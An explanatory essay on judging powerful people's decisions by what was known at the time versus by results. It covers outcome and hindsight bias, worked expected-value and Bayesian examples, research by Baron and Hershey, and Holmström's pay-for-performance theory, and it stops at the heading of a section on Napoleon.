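# Judging a powerful person's decision before its outcome is known

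## What it means to judge a decision before its result is known

An early verdict is a judgment of a decision before its main results are known. A board gives one when it renews a chief executive's contract halfway through a merger. Voters give one when an election falls two years into a ten-year reform, and journalists often give one within hours of a decision. Courts and historians usually judge after the result is known, and they have to work out how the choice looked to someone who did not yet know it.

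Most writers on the subject start by distinguishing the quality of a decision from its outcome. Decision quality is how good the choice was, given the decider's options, information and aims at the time. The outcome is what followed, which depends on chance and other people as well as on the decision. The distinction dates back to at least 1662, when Antoine Arnauld complained that people censure an agent who acted wisely for harm that came about by chance. Baron and Hershey (1988) quote him in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, along with Ward Edwards, who in 1984 called the point familiar and elementary and concluded that a decision "is therefore a bet".

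### Two bets

Suppose a company can spend $10bn on one of two projects. The long shot has a 20% chance of paying $80bn and otherwise pays nothing. The safe-looking bet has a 90% chance of paying $10.5bn and otherwise pays nothing. The expected value of a choice is the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability:

- long shot: 0.2 × $80bn − $10bn = +$6bn
- safe-looking bet: 0.9 × $10.5bn − $10bn = −$0.55bn

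The long shot is much the better choice, even though it fails four times in five. The safe-looking bet succeeds nine times in ten but loses money on average, because nine gains of half a billion do not make up for one loss of ten billion. Someone who judges by the result of a single try will therefore usually condemn the right choice and praise the wrong one.

The example is simpler than real decisions because it assumes that the company can survive a $10bn loss and that everybody knows the odds. In real cases people disagree about the odds, and they are tempted to let the result settle the argument. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, accepts outcomes as a direct measure of decision quality only under strong assumptions, for instance that the decision-maker has proper incentives and enough information to learn the true probabilities. Helzner proposes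 instead to ignore outcomes and test whether a person's choices are consistent with one another. This test requires many choices, though, and someone who passes it may still hold foolish beliefs.

### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

Two errors beset anyone who judges after the event, and people often run them together.

Hindsight bias is the belief, after learning of an event, that it was more predictable than it was. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, give the example of a voter who thinks in August 2008 that Barack Obama has about a 60% chance of becoming president. After Obama wins, the voter concludes that the chance in August was at least 80%. The error may lie in memory ("I said it would happen"), in a belief about the world ("it had to happen") or in a belief about oneself ("I knew it would happen").

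Outcome bias is rating a decision by its result even when the judge knows everything the decider knew. A judge can show this bias without misjudging any probabilities.

Suppose the long shot fails and two directors review the decision. Director A now believes that the chance of success was never above 5%. At 5%, the expected value was 0.05 × $80bn − $10bn, or −$6bn, so A condemns the choice. The arithmetic is right, but hindsight bias has led A to the wrong probability. Director B accepts that the chance was 20% and that the bet was worth +$6bn, but still marks the choice down because the money was lost, which is outcome bias. A dated memo recording the original 20% would correct A's error but not B's, because B already accepts that figure.

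Baron and Hershey isolated the second error by telling people the odds of a risky operation. People still rated the decision to operate lower when the patient died. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of survey answers from more than 2,000 people, reproduces this result. Outside the laboratory, the two errors can add up. *Moral luck in investment contexts* reviews research that attributes most of the effect of outcomes on moral judgment to hindsight bias, so a judge who looks like Director B may often be a Director A who has not stated a probability.

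Hindsight still has its uses. Roese and Vohs distinguish between reasonable and unreasonable ones. Suppose an X-ray shows a tumour that the unaided eye could not see on an earlier X-ray. The patient's present doctor should certainly act on the new X-ray, but it is unreasonable to hold that the previous doctor should have seen the tumour on the old one. The law of many countries likewise allows a court to judge defendants only on what they could reasonably have known when they acted. This test is broader than asking what they actually knew, because people who never looked can also fail it.

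Judging a decision also differs from assigning blame. Baron and Hershey point out that punishing people more heavily for worse consequences can be sensible policy, because outsiders seldom know what an actor knew, and the size of the harm gives some indication of how negligent the actor was. People do seem to partly separate judgment from blame. In *Investigators are human too*, a study of how people judge patient-safety incidents, participants held staff more responsible when the harm was worse but did not rate the worse incidents as more avoidable.

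### What the decider knew and what the judge knows

Baron and Hershey sort information about possible results and their probabilities into three classes. Actor information is what the decider knew at the time and the judge does not. Judge information is what the judge knows and the decider did not, above all the result. Joint information is what both have.

The sorting shows when a judge may fairly use a result. If there is no actor information, because the judge has seen every memo and forecast the decider saw, the result doesn't help in judging the decision. If there is a good deal of it, the result is a clue to what the decider knew. Someone who knows only that a space shuttle has exploded can reasonably suspect a bad decision somewhere. Baron and Hershey think the clue matters most when deciders have a motive to mislead the people who evaluate them. They also allow judges to use results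 in a run of similar decisions, since a player drawing cards from an unfamiliar deck learns something about the next draw, as they would not with an ordinary deck if they put each card back.

How far a result should move a judge follows from Bayes' rule, which in the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003), calls the odds ratio rule comes to one line:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

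The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose someone judging a minister's decision gives even odds that it was sound, and thinks that sound decisions of this kind have good results 60% of the time and unsound ones 30%. A good result then has a likelihood ratio of 2. Multiplying the original odds of 1:1 by 2 gives 2:1, so the probability that the decision was sound rises from 50% to 67%.

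Failure can also be evidence that a decision was good. Suppose a judge knows that the company chose either the long shot or the safe-looking bet, considers each equally likely, and then learns only that the project failed. Failure had an 80% chance under the long shot and a 10% chance under the safe-looking bet, so the odds that the company chose the long shot, which was the better choice, rise to 8 to 1. Whether failure counts against a decider depends on the kind of bets that people in that position take, and a judge who has no view on that cannot work out the odds.

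Even when it is clear which conclusion a single case supports, the case is usually weak evidence. Krueger (2020), in *Prediction and Explanation in a Postmodern World*, describes an experiment in which a treatment raises the average score by 0.4 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual scores spread), an effect size Krueger considers realistic for psychology. An observer who sees one above-average score and guesses that the person had the treatment will be right 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip.

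### What a verdict has to fix

Two people can agree on every fact about a decision and still give opposite verdicts because they disagree about whose aims count, how to measure whether those aims were met, how long to keep counting results (the horizon), and what would have happened if the decision had gone the other way (the counterfactual).

Australia's carbon price illustrates all four. In 2011 Julia Gillard's Labor government passed a law that put a fixed charge on large emitters. Andrews (2026), in *Whose Success Counts?*, reports that emissions from electricity fell by 7 to 11% relative to earlier years while the economy kept growing. Retail electricity prices rose by 8 to 12% in 2012–13. Labor lost the 2013 election, and the new government repealed the law the next year.

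The charge was working by the government's aims, but not by those of households, who cared about bills and fairness. Andrews also asked 121 experienced practitioners how often they consider each of thirty criteria of policy success, from 1 (never) to 5 (always). Politicians in executive posts averaged 4.25 for whether a policy enhances its patrons' reputation or influence, compared with 3.30 among the officials who design policies. The designers gave their highest score, 4.63, to whether a programme meets its goals as defined. These are small groups of Andrews's own former students, 26 politicians and 36 designers, so the exact figures matter less than the gap. Strictly, judging the quality of a decision means taking the decider's aims as given. A voter is free to reject those aims, but it helps to say that this is a judgment of the aims. ANZSOG, the Australia and New Zealand School of Government,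 summarises a framework for assessing policy pilots in which evaluators are asked to state whose perspective they are judging from.

Even when a policy is judged by the government's own aims, the verdict can depend on which kind of success is measured. McConnell's *Policy Success, Policy Failure and Grey Areas In-Between* separates success in process (getting a policy adopted by legitimate means and with a lasting coalition), in the programme, and in politics. A policy can do well on one and badly on another, hence the phrase "good politics but bad policy". The carbon price did better as policy than as politics.

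The outcome a judge assesses depends on the cutoff date, because the scheme was functioning in mid-2013 but had been repealed by the end of 2014.

The counterfactual is the hardest of the four to establish because nobody observes it. Andrews cites a fall in Australia's emissions from 410 to 393 million tons between 2008 and 2013. But Parliament passed the law only in 2011, so some of that fall may have had nothing to do with the charge. The relevant comparison is with what emissions would have been without it. Baron and Hershey make the same point about medicine, where doctors usually never learn what the other option would have led to. In business, the comparison is often with a more ordinary investment. If $10bn in an index fund would have grown to $10.8bn over the same period, the safe-looking bet was a disappointment even if it made a smaller profit.

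### What is different about powerful deciders

Everything so far also applies to judging the decisions of a surgeon or a shopkeeper. The decisions of heads of government and the owners of very large companies are harder to judge.

Powerful people have information that outsiders lack, such as a minister's intelligence reports or a chief executive's unpublished accounts. Two formal models of elections suggest that outsiders can't reliably infer this information from the decision itself. In *The Unelected Hand?* (2024), a good politician may propose a policy that they know to be worse for voters, because voters take that policy as a sign of a good politician. In *Information Revelation in Constant-Sum Games* (2024), candidates instead overreact to their private information. Both models idealise candidates and voters, but in both, concern for the voters' verdict can lead candidates away from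 the policy that their information best supports.

Powerful people also have deep resources, so a loss that would ruin a smaller firm is only a bad year for them. And they make many bets. The Fox Business article *Amazon's Jeff Bezos Makes Failing a Key Part of Winning* quotes a 2016 letter in which Bezos advised taking a 10% chance of a hundredfold payoff every time, while expecting to be wrong nine times in ten. If a single long shot makes money 20% of the time, and two successes in ten are enough to make money overall, then ten independent long shots make money about 62% of the time. Looking at one failed project or one famous success from such a series therefore teaches a judge very little about the person who runs it.

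Finally, powerful people can change the result after they have made the decision. The politicians in Andrews's survey fund and defend policies after choosing them. McConnell counts control of the agenda, including the sidelining of critics, among the marks of political success, so a government can influence how its decision is judged as well as what happens. A company owner who spends a further $75bn to get the long shot to its $80bn payoff can point to a working product, but has lost $5bn overall. The rescue was a separate decision with its own costs, and anyone who treats the two decisions as one will credit the original bet with a success that the owner bought later.

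### The competing views

Some people think a verdict should rest only on the options, information and aims the decider had at the time, so a judge who knows these need not wait for the result. Others think outsiders should judge by results, because they can rarely learn what a powerful person knew and because results are harder to misrepresent than reasons. A third group would withhold judgment until the main results are in. A fourth considers the later choices a decision makes possible, such as expanding a project or abandoning it with little loss, and may approve of a step that loses money by itself. A fifth thinks a verdict must start with how large a loss the decider could bear, since a bet that is prudent for one person can be reckless for another.

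Part of this disagreement is about values, and evidence will not settle it, but much of it depends on three questions of fact. The first is whether anyone can tell foresight from luck. In *To Act or not to Act?* (2020), another formal model, voters want to distinguish a competent leader from an incompetent one who got lucky, and in some cases they never learn the true state of affairs. If a long enough track record does separate the two in practice, judging by results becomes much easier to defend. The second question is how well early verdicts have held up. If first reactions predict final results tolerably well, people who wait give up useful judgments for little gain in accuracy. The third is whether observers can put a known result out of their minds. If they cannot, historians will be unable to judge a decision only by what the decision-maker knew, and verdicts written down before the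 result will be more trustworthy.

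## Judging by what was known at the time

When King Xerxes of Persia told an assembly of nobles that he meant to invade Greece, his uncle Artabanus spoke against it. In *Histories*, Herodotus has Artabanus say that a well-laid plan is no less good if chance later defeats it, and that someone who plans badly and succeeds has won only "a prize of chance".

Xerxes invaded anyway and lost. By Artabanus's own maxim, the defeat does not prove that his advice was good, so its merit depends on the reasons he gave. Herodotus has him point out that Xerxes' father had lost many good men marching against the Scythians, a nomadic people, and that the Greeks were reputed to be much better fighters than the Scythians on land and at sea. The plan also relied on a bridge across the Hellespont, which the Greeks might destroy behind the army. Everyone in the assembly could weigh these reasons before the invasion.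 People who judge a decision by what the decider knew think that a historian should weigh the same reasons and ignore the defeat.

Decision analysts have built a discipline on this idea. Keeney, in *Decision Analysis*, describes the field as "a formalization of common sense" for problems too complex to settle informally. *Engineering Good Decisions* (Matheson et al., 2026) recounts that a participant in a General Electric seminar asked Ronald Howard, the Stanford engineer who named the field, whether his methods could help with a decision about nuclear waste. Howard said yes, then spent the night wondering how. His group later studied, for the US government, whether to seed hurricanes to weaken them. Hurricanes gain and lose strength naturally, so a storm that grew worse after seeding would be poor evidence that seeding it was a mistake.

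*The Clarity Test*, from the consulting firm SDG, quotes the firm's co-founder Howard as writing in 1968 that people should judge a decision only by the process used and the information available at the time. Howard also held that a probability describes what somebody knows, so two people with different information can both be right to give different odds. A historian who has read the enemy's archives may put a general's chance of victory at 5%, and the general may still have been right to put it at 40%.

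Baron and Hershey quote Ward Edwards, who called a decision a bet and said that judging it "must depend on the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome". The stakes are easy to forget. *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026), a National Academies guide that draws on the experience of transport officials, praises poker players for avoiding "resulting", their term for calling a play bad because it lost one hand. But it also defines the correct play as the one most likely to win, even if the chance is only 51%. By that rule, a company should prefer the safe-looking bet, which wins nine times in ten but loses money on average, to the long shot.

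### A right choice that cannot turn out best

The philosopher Frank Jackson presented a stronger case in 1991, which Mason (2013) quotes in full in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*. A doctor, Jill, is treating a patient, John, for a skin complaint that is minor but not trivial. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which.

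Suppose that relief is worth 80, a complete cure 100 and death −10,000, that drug A is certain to bring relief, and that Jill gives B and C even odds of being the cure:

- drug A: 80
- drug B or drug C: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−10,000) = −4,950

Jill should prescribe A, and other figures would not change that as long as death is far worse than a rash. Artabanus was thinking of good plans that happen to fail, but Jill's choice is good even though she knows when she makes it that one of the other two drugs would do better.

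A critic who later discovers that B was the cure has not found a mistake, because Jill already knew that either B or C would beat A. Powerful people often make choices like hers and face this kind of criticism. A government that orders two vaccines, expecting only one to work, knows that it will waste the money it spends on the other. An auditor who later identifies the useless one has learned nothing about whether ordering both was wise.

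Some philosophers, whom Mason calls objectivists, disagree and hold that the right act is whichever one would in fact have the best consequences. Fred Feldman takes this view even of a case with the same structure as Jackson's. Mason concedes that the example alone does not refute Feldman, because people use "right" in several senses. If Jill later learns that blood type determines which drug is the cure, she can sensibly say that B would have been right, and John can just as sensibly say that she did right to give him A. Jill is drawing a lesson for future patients, while John is judging his doctor. When we judge someone for a decision, we are making John's kind of judgment.

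The objectivist sense also has odd implications when a risky decision turns out well. Mason imagines a driver who speeds through a dark junction to get home and send an email that may save many people money. The driver would probably see any other car, but might not. If no car happens to be coming, an objectivist has to say the driver acted rightly.

People who judge a decision by the information available at the time still have to decide whose beliefs to use. If they use the decider's own, then it makes sense for a chief executive who sincerely but absurdly believes a product cannot fail to stake the company on it. The beliefs of a perfectly rational person are no better a standard, because such a person would never get into many of the situations in which real people have to choose. Mason uses what a reasonable person would have believed in the circumstances, meaning someone competent but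 not exceptional at estimating probabilities. By this standard the chief executive chose badly, and so did a minister who never asked an obvious question. Mason also applies the standard to the decider's values, whereas a judge of decision quality takes those as given.

### Working through a decision

Someone judging a decision can follow much the same steps as someone making one carefully. The Decision Education Foundation's *Defining Decision Quality* has a six-part checklist for people making a choice: a clear problem, clear aims, good alternatives, relevant information, sound reasoning, and commitment to following through. An outsider looking back can usually check the middle four more easily than the first and last.

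Judging a decision starts with the options that were actually available, including delay, a smaller version and doing nothing. A judge who looks for missed options only after failures will overlook those in decisions that turned out well. Baron and Hershey note that a bad result makes people think of alternatives the decider could have considered, although those alternatives were just as available when the result was good.

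The next step is to collect the forecasts, warnings and advice that existed on the day of the decision, and to set aside whatever arrived later. This step also includes noting what information a reasonable person in that post would have asked for.

The next step is to put a probability on each main result, as a range if necessary. Sometimes even a range isn't possible. Mason discusses Holly Smith's example of a doctor who knows the worst that could happen under each of three treatments, but none of the odds. Depending on the treatment, the patient could lose the use of a foot, the left hand or the right hand. Someone judging that doctor can ask only whether he dealt sensibly with not knowing the odds.

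After estimating the odds, a judge weighs the stakes, usually by multiplying the value of each possible result by its probability and adding these up. Mason allows for exceptions, such as when the risk falls mainly on one person or group. It may then be better to choose the option whose worst result is least bad. The stakes also include disasters that could have happened but did not. In *Histories*, Artabanus calls it fearful even to hear that the king's whole power once depended on one man during the Scythian campaign. The king got home, so a judge who looked only at results would miss that danger.

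The last step is to ask what the decider should have found out first. Suppose the company with the $10bn long shot could have run a pilot that would show for certain whether the project would pay. Without the pilot, the bet is worth +$6bn. With it, the company spends the $10bn only in the one case in five where it will get $80bn back:

0.2 × ($80bn − $10bn) = +$14bn, before the cost of the pilot

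The pilot is therefore worth up to $8bn. If it cost $1bn and the board skipped it, the board chose badly. Its bet had a positive expected value, but skipping the pilot gave up $7bn on average. That judgment would change if a rival could have taken the market while the pilot ran.

Inquiry can also be worthless. In Baron and Hershey's second experiment, a woman has a 5% chance of a cancer, and she and her doctor agree to treat it at once only if the probability reaches 20%. An X-ray would detect 80% of cancers and give a false alarm for 20% of healthy patients. After a positive X-ray, the probability of cancer would be:

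(0.05 × 0.8) ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 0.04 ÷ 0.23 ≈ 17%

Even a positive X-ray would leave the probability of cancer below 20%, too low to justify treatment. The X-ray also carried a cost and some danger, so the doctor should skip it. But the 41 students in the experiment rated the doctor who ordered the useless X-ray above the one who correctly skipped it. On a scale from −30 to 30, they gave the doctor who ordered it 16.8 when the woman turned out to be healthy and 11.2 when she had cancer. They gave the doctor who skipped it −1.0 and −9.3.

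In Herodotus, Xerxes makes a similar point when Artabanus raises still more dangers, replying that someone who took everything equally into account would never do anything. His reply is reasonable about inquiry in general, but it doesn't address the particular worry about the bridge.

### What people do when they know the odds

Few people go through these steps when they judge a decision, and the outcome sways them even when someone else has gone through the steps for them. In their first experiment, Baron and Hershey gave 20 students fifteen medical cases and asked them to rate the thinking behind each decision on a seven-point scale, from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite decision would be inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, chest pain has forced a 55-year-old man to stop work. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to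 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His doctor goes ahead with the operation. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

Across seven pairs of cases that differed only in the result, students rated successes 0.70 higher than the matched failures. The design probably reduced this gap, because every student saw both versions of each case and many said they remembered their earlier rating and repeated it.

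Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether they should have taken the result into account. Seven said no and one was unsure. The seven had still rated successes higher, and so had all four students who said they had ignored the result.

The students' ratings might be defensible if they suspected that the doctor knew more than the description gave. The gap did shrink, to 0.48, in the cases where the patient made the decision. This defence is weaker for the experiments on gambles. In one, a man chose between $200 and an 80% chance of $300, worth $240 on average, with the gamble settled by a fair roulette wheel. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated the decision to gamble at 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. They rated the decision to take the $200 at 15.1 when the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won, so even the result of an option he had rejected affected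 their ratings.

The bias also affected whom people trusted. In another experiment, 111 students learned how a fellow student had chosen between an ordinary pack of cards, half red and half black, and a mystery pack with unknown proportions. A red card won $20 for both of them. In two of the four versions, the fellow student drew first from the mystery pack and then from the ordinary one. Switching packs was a mistake after a red card, which suggested that the mystery pack held more reds, but sensible after a black one. Of the 29 students who saw the mistaken switch, with both draws winning, 13 became more willing to let the fellow student choose for them and one became less willing. Of the 29 who saw the sensible switch, with both draws losing, three became more willing and 12 less. On balance, students trusted the fellow student more after the mistake than after the sensible choice. A board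 may do the same when it promotes whoever had a good year.

The original study had only 20 students, and the size of the effect remained uncertain for years. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues ran the heart case again online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. Participants rated the doctor's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a failure. When the patient made the decision, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90. These gaps are 1.10 and 0.77 standard deviations. The gaps in the original students' ratings of the same cases were 0.53 and 0.21, but Aiyer and colleagues urge caution in comparing the two sets because each of the original students saw every version.

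When participants explained their ratings, some objected on ethical grounds, mostly saying that the patient should have decided, not the doctor. Of those who read that the operation had failed and the patient had died, 29 raised such a concern, compared with 16 of a similar number who read that it had succeeded. The objection is equally valid in both cases.

The new participants disagreed with the original students about whether the result should count. Their average answer was above 4 on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes), and only 44 of them said it should not count. Those 44 still rated successes higher, by 0.64 standard deviations, so they did not meet their own standard. Most of the others were applying a standard they accepted, and a decision analyst has to persuade them that it is wrong. But some of the support for counting the result may have come from the procedure.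 Before the ratings, Aiyer and colleagues asked everyone whether the operation had succeeded, which may have suggested that success was relevant.

Coaches have much more at stake than people filling in a questionnaire. *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked* (Lefgren, Platt and Price, 2015) examined how professional basketball coaches changed their strategy after narrow wins and narrow losses. The difference between the two is mostly luck. In Behavioral Scientist's *The Blame Game*, Price explains that teams that won by one point and teams that lost by one had almost the same record over the five games before and the five games after. Yet in data from more than 20,000 games, coaches were 17% more likely to change their starting line-up after a close loss than after a close win. An article from the researchers' university, BYU's *“Moral victories” might spare you from losing again*, reports changes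 after a quarter of narrow wins and a third of narrow losses, rounder figures that imply a larger difference. It estimates that these hasty changes lose each team about one extra game per season.

Coaches know why they picked a line-up, so hidden information cannot explain this result as it might explain voters' reactions to a failed policy. Coaches did react to pure luck, but only slightly. They have little influence over opponents' free throws, yet they were about half a percentage point more likely to change the starters when opponents made 80% of them instead of 70%. Lefgren and colleagues had earlier found, in a working paper on American football, that coaches revised their attacking strategy even when the defence was to blame for a defeat. Meier, Flepp and Franck (2023), in *Replication*, confirmed the basketball result and found the same pattern in women's professional basketball,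 college basketball and American football, although it had weakened over time in some cases.

Some coaches may know that a one-point loss means little but change the line-up anyway because owners and fans expect them to do something. In that case, the owners and fans are biased, and the coach is giving in to them.

### When outsiders cannot see what the decider saw

In the medical cases and the gambles, the experimenters gave the judges everything the decider knew. Voters and shareholders never have all that information, and what they see may come from the person they are judging. A minister who has already decided can commission a study from consultants who are sure to agree. Officials can keep an awkward forecast out of the minutes, or write a memo mainly to look prudent if an inquiry ever reads it. The ratings of the useless X-ray suggest that such displays would work, and powerful people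 would put more effort into them if everyone judged decisions by the written record.

This is a serious objection, but it exaggerates how much an outsider needs to know. A judge rarely needs the exact probability the decider had in mind, and it is often enough to know whether it was above or below the break-even point. The long shot breaks even at a 12.5% chance of success, since $10bn is 12.5% of $80bn. If 30 of 200 similar projects had paid off on that scale, an outsider would start from a base rate of 15% and could tentatively approve of the bet without seeing any internal documents. The safe-looking bet breaks even only at about 95%. A chief executive who defends it by citing secret information has to claim that it lowered the estimated risk of failure from 10% to less than 5%. That claim is specific, and the board can ask for the evidence in confidence.

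Leaders usually give public reasons for large decisions too, and an outsider can check whether those reasons, if true, would justify the choice. If they wouldn't, the decision is justified only if the leader has a better reason that hasn't been made public. The alternatives are often public as well, because other governments or rival firms faced a similar choice at about the same time and some chose differently. Artabanus based his whole case on public information like this, citing a past campaign, the Greeks' reputation and the obvious weakness of a bridge.

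Warnings from opponents, dated before the decision, are harder to stage than a memo from the decider's own office, and so more trustworthy. A study that could not have changed the choice, whatever it found, deserves no more credit than the X-ray. American courts similarly look at process when they apply the business judgment rule, which generally protects directors who informed themselves and acted in good faith.

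Private information is sometimes decisive, as when a government goes to war because of a secret report. An outsider can then give only a conditional verdict, for instance that the war was justified if the chance of an imminent attack was above one in three, and unjustified otherwise. The outsider may learn little about whether the chance was that high from how the war ended, and would learn much more from the report, which already existed when the government made its decision.

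## Judging by results

Most outsiders never read the secret report, but they eventually learn how the war went. People who judge by results think the outcome is usually the best evidence they will get, since leaders have more control over the reasons they give than over how a war ends. Even Baron and Hershey, whose experiments showed how readily people misuse results, accept part of this argument. They agree that someone who doesn't know the odds the decision-maker faced can reasonably suppose that an outcome was more likely if it happened than if it didn't.

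### What one result reveals

Suppose two chief executives each back a $10bn long shot that would pay $80bn, and each tells the board that it has a 20% chance. One is an expert, whose long shots really do have a 20% chance and are worth +$6bn on average. The other is an optimist, who mistakes 5% chances for 20% ones and whose long shots are worth −$6bn. An outsider is watching one of the two, cannot tell which, and starts at even odds. After one result, the probability that this is the expert is:

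- after a success: (0.5 × 0.20) ÷ (0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 80%
- after a failure: (0.5 × 0.80) ÷ (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 46%

The expert succeeds four times as often as the optimist, so a success is strong evidence of expertise. But both usually fail, the expert 80% of the time and the optimist 95%, so the outsider learns very little from a failure. About eight failures would cancel out one success.

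These probabilities matter to a board deciding whether to fund the same person's next long shot. Before any result, the chance of success is 12.5%, the break-even point. A success raises it to 17%, which gives the next bet an expected value of $3.6bn, while a failure lowers it to 11.9%, for an expected value of −$0.5bn.

When projects ought to be safe, failures are more informative than successes. If the expert's safe projects succeed 90% of the time and the optimist's 60%, a success raises the probability that the person is the expert from 50% to only 60%, while a failure lowers it to 20%. Baron and Hershey remark that people do not usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turned out well. That makes sense for bridges and hospitals, where success is normal. With long shots, a board would probably learn more from an inquiry into the rare success.

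None of this applies if the outsider has read the engineers' reports and knows that the project had a 20% chance. Such a project succeeds one time in five no matter who proposed it, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Baron and Hershey note that outcomes also give no information about a decider's values, even for a judge who knows nothing else about them. For example, a minister who wins a war may have fought it to gain votes in an election.

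The 80% figure also depends on starting at even odds. If nine in ten of the people who propose long shots are optimists, one success raises the probability that the proposer is an expert from 10% to only 31%, and the winner is still more likely to be a lucky optimist. The public may also not see a fair sample of results. If 100 optimists each spend $10bn on a 5% chance of $80bn, about five of them will succeed. The group will have spent $1,000bn to get back about $400bn, but anyone who hears only from the five winners will conclude that long shots are profitable.

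People may judge a decision by its result because they infer from the result how well the decision was made, and psychologists have disagreed about how far this excuses them. Lipshitz (1989), in *Either a medal or a corporal*, gave Israeli army officers four versions of a military case in which a commander either obeyed orders or disobeyed them to do what the situation required, and either succeeded or failed. The officers considered the successful decisions more justified and thought they came from a better decision process. Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, objected that research had not shown such judgments to be biased. Their earlier work suggests why, since a judge who is unsure what a commander knew may treat the result as a clue.

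In a reply also called *Judgment by Outcomes*, Lipshitz (1995) argued that their criticism relied on a probabilistic version of "affirming the consequent". This is the fallacy of concluding that it has rained because the street is wet and rain makes streets wet. The probabilistic version would be that a decision that turned out well was probably good, because good decisions usually turn out well. Lipshitz added that researchers can study how people judge by outcomes without settling whether those people are biased.

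The argument does fail in that form, because it leaves out how often bad decisions turn out well. The safe-looking bet, for example, is a bad decision that succeeds nine times in ten. But someone who also estimates that rate, and the prior odds that the decision was good, is making the same valid calculation as the outsider above. An officer could therefore defend favouring the successful commander by arguing that sound commanders win more often than unsound ones in that kind of action. This is plausible for most battles, but less so for a desperate rearguard action that even the best commander would probably lose.

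### Paying and dismissing leaders

Another reason for a board to count results is that promising to do so can change how a chief executive behaves. In *Moral hazard and observability* (1979), the economist Bengt Holmström worked out which results should count. In his model, an owner hires a manager whose effort the owner cannot see, and the result depends on both effort and chance. A flat salary gives the manager no financial reason to work hard. Pay that varies with results does, but it also exposes the manager to luck, and a manager who dislikes risk will want compensation for that.

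Holmström (2016), in the Nobel lecture *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, gives the best compromise for a manager who can choose only high or low effort:

1 ÷ u′(s) = λ + μ × (1 − L ÷ H)

Here s is the manager's pay after a particular result, and u′(s) is how much the manager would value one more dollar at that pay. H and L are the probabilities of the result under high and low effort. The constants λ and μ are just large enough to make the manager accept the job and work hard.

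Suppose high effort finds long shots with a 20% chance and low effort finds ones with a 5% chance. If the manager values every 1% rise in pay equally, the left-hand side is simply s. With λ at $10m and μ at $4m, the pay is:

- after a success: 10 + 4 × (1 − 0.05 ÷ 0.20) = $13m
- after a failure: 10 + 4 × (1 − 0.95 ÷ 0.80) = $9.25m

A success adds $3m to the average pay of $10m, while a failure takes away only $0.75m, because a failed long shot is weak evidence of low effort. Holmström finds it surprising that evidence matters here at all. The owner in the model already knows that the manager will work hard, since the contract makes it worthwhile, and so learns nothing about effort from the result. A board that withholds a bonus after a failure may therefore be keeping to an agreement without thinking that the decision was bad.

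The most general finding, the informativeness principle, is that a contract should use another piece of information if and only if it adds something about what the manager did, beyond the information already in use. Even a very rough indicator is worth having if it costs nothing to collect and use. But under this principle, owners should also disregard some results. When a natural disaster destroys the crop, farm workers should not lose pay for the poor harvest beyond the share of the risk they agreed to carry. A repairman should get more when the part that broke was outside his control.

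A better result can even count against a manager. If an oil company's profits rise by 5% while its rivals' rise by 20%, the increase mostly reflects good times for the industry, and a competent manager should have done better. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* points out that many chief executives' bonuses still ignore how other companies in the industry performed. Holmström warns against completely removing the effect of the oil price from oil executives' pay, because they would then have less reason to consider it when they invest.

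The principle also limits Baron and Hershey's argument that the size of a harm is a clue to how negligent someone was. Holmström considers a householder whose precautions make a break-in less likely but don't affect how much the burglars take. The insurer should deduct a fixed amount after any break-in and cover the rest of the loss. Similarly, a minister who neglects dam inspections makes a breach more likely, but the inspections don't affect whether the dam breaks by day or at night, when more people are asleep below it, so the higher death toll at night is not evidence of greater neglect.

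If the owner could see the manager's effort directly, results would add nothing. Baron and Hershey reached the same limit on the usefulness of results. When useful results arrive late, the owner should delay pay until then. Holmström considers it clearly unsound that companies in the 1990s let executives sell their share options so quickly.

A board considering dismissal also has to ask who would do better next. After one failed long shot, the chief executive's next long shot is worth about $0.5bn less on average than one taken by a replacement who has even odds of being the expert. If changing leaders costs more than that, the board should keep the current one. It might still dismiss the chief executive as a warning to others. Baron and Hershey allow that punishing worse results more severely may set a clearer precedent, even when everyone knows what the decision-maker knew, but they compare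 this to the utilitarian case for punishing the innocent. They also urge caution where people may be relying too much on results and the consequences are serious, as in malpractice suits and elections.

The greatest danger of paying for results is that it rewards reckless gambles. The manager in the example chooses only how hard to work, but a real chief executive also chooses which risks to take. If the contract pays $13m for an $80bn success and $9.25m otherwise, a chief executive with no good project can take a gamble with a 5% chance of success and lose no pay if it fails. The company loses $6bn on average. To prevent this, the board has to examine the odds before it approves the gamble, which means judging the decision as well as the result. The informativeness principle also supports this, because an independent estimate of the odds is evidence of whether the chief executive did the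 work.

Holmström's later work also gives reasons to keep rewards for results modest. If pay rises in a straight line with the result, the share of any gain that the manager should keep is:

1 ÷ (1 + r × σ² × c″)

Here r is the manager's dislike of risk, σ² measures how much luck affects the result, and c″ is how quickly extra effort becomes more burdensome. If their product is 1, the manager should keep half. If σ² then becomes nine times as large, the share falls to a tenth.

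Strong incentives can also divert people from work that is hard to measure. The American bank Wells Fargo measured its branch managers' sales daily, and some managers opened accounts that customers had not asked for. Holmström cites estimates that these accounts earned the bank about $2.6m, while the penalties came to $185m and the damage to its reputation was much greater. He now thinks companies should usually avoid strong financial incentives for their own staff.

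### Napoleon in Moscow

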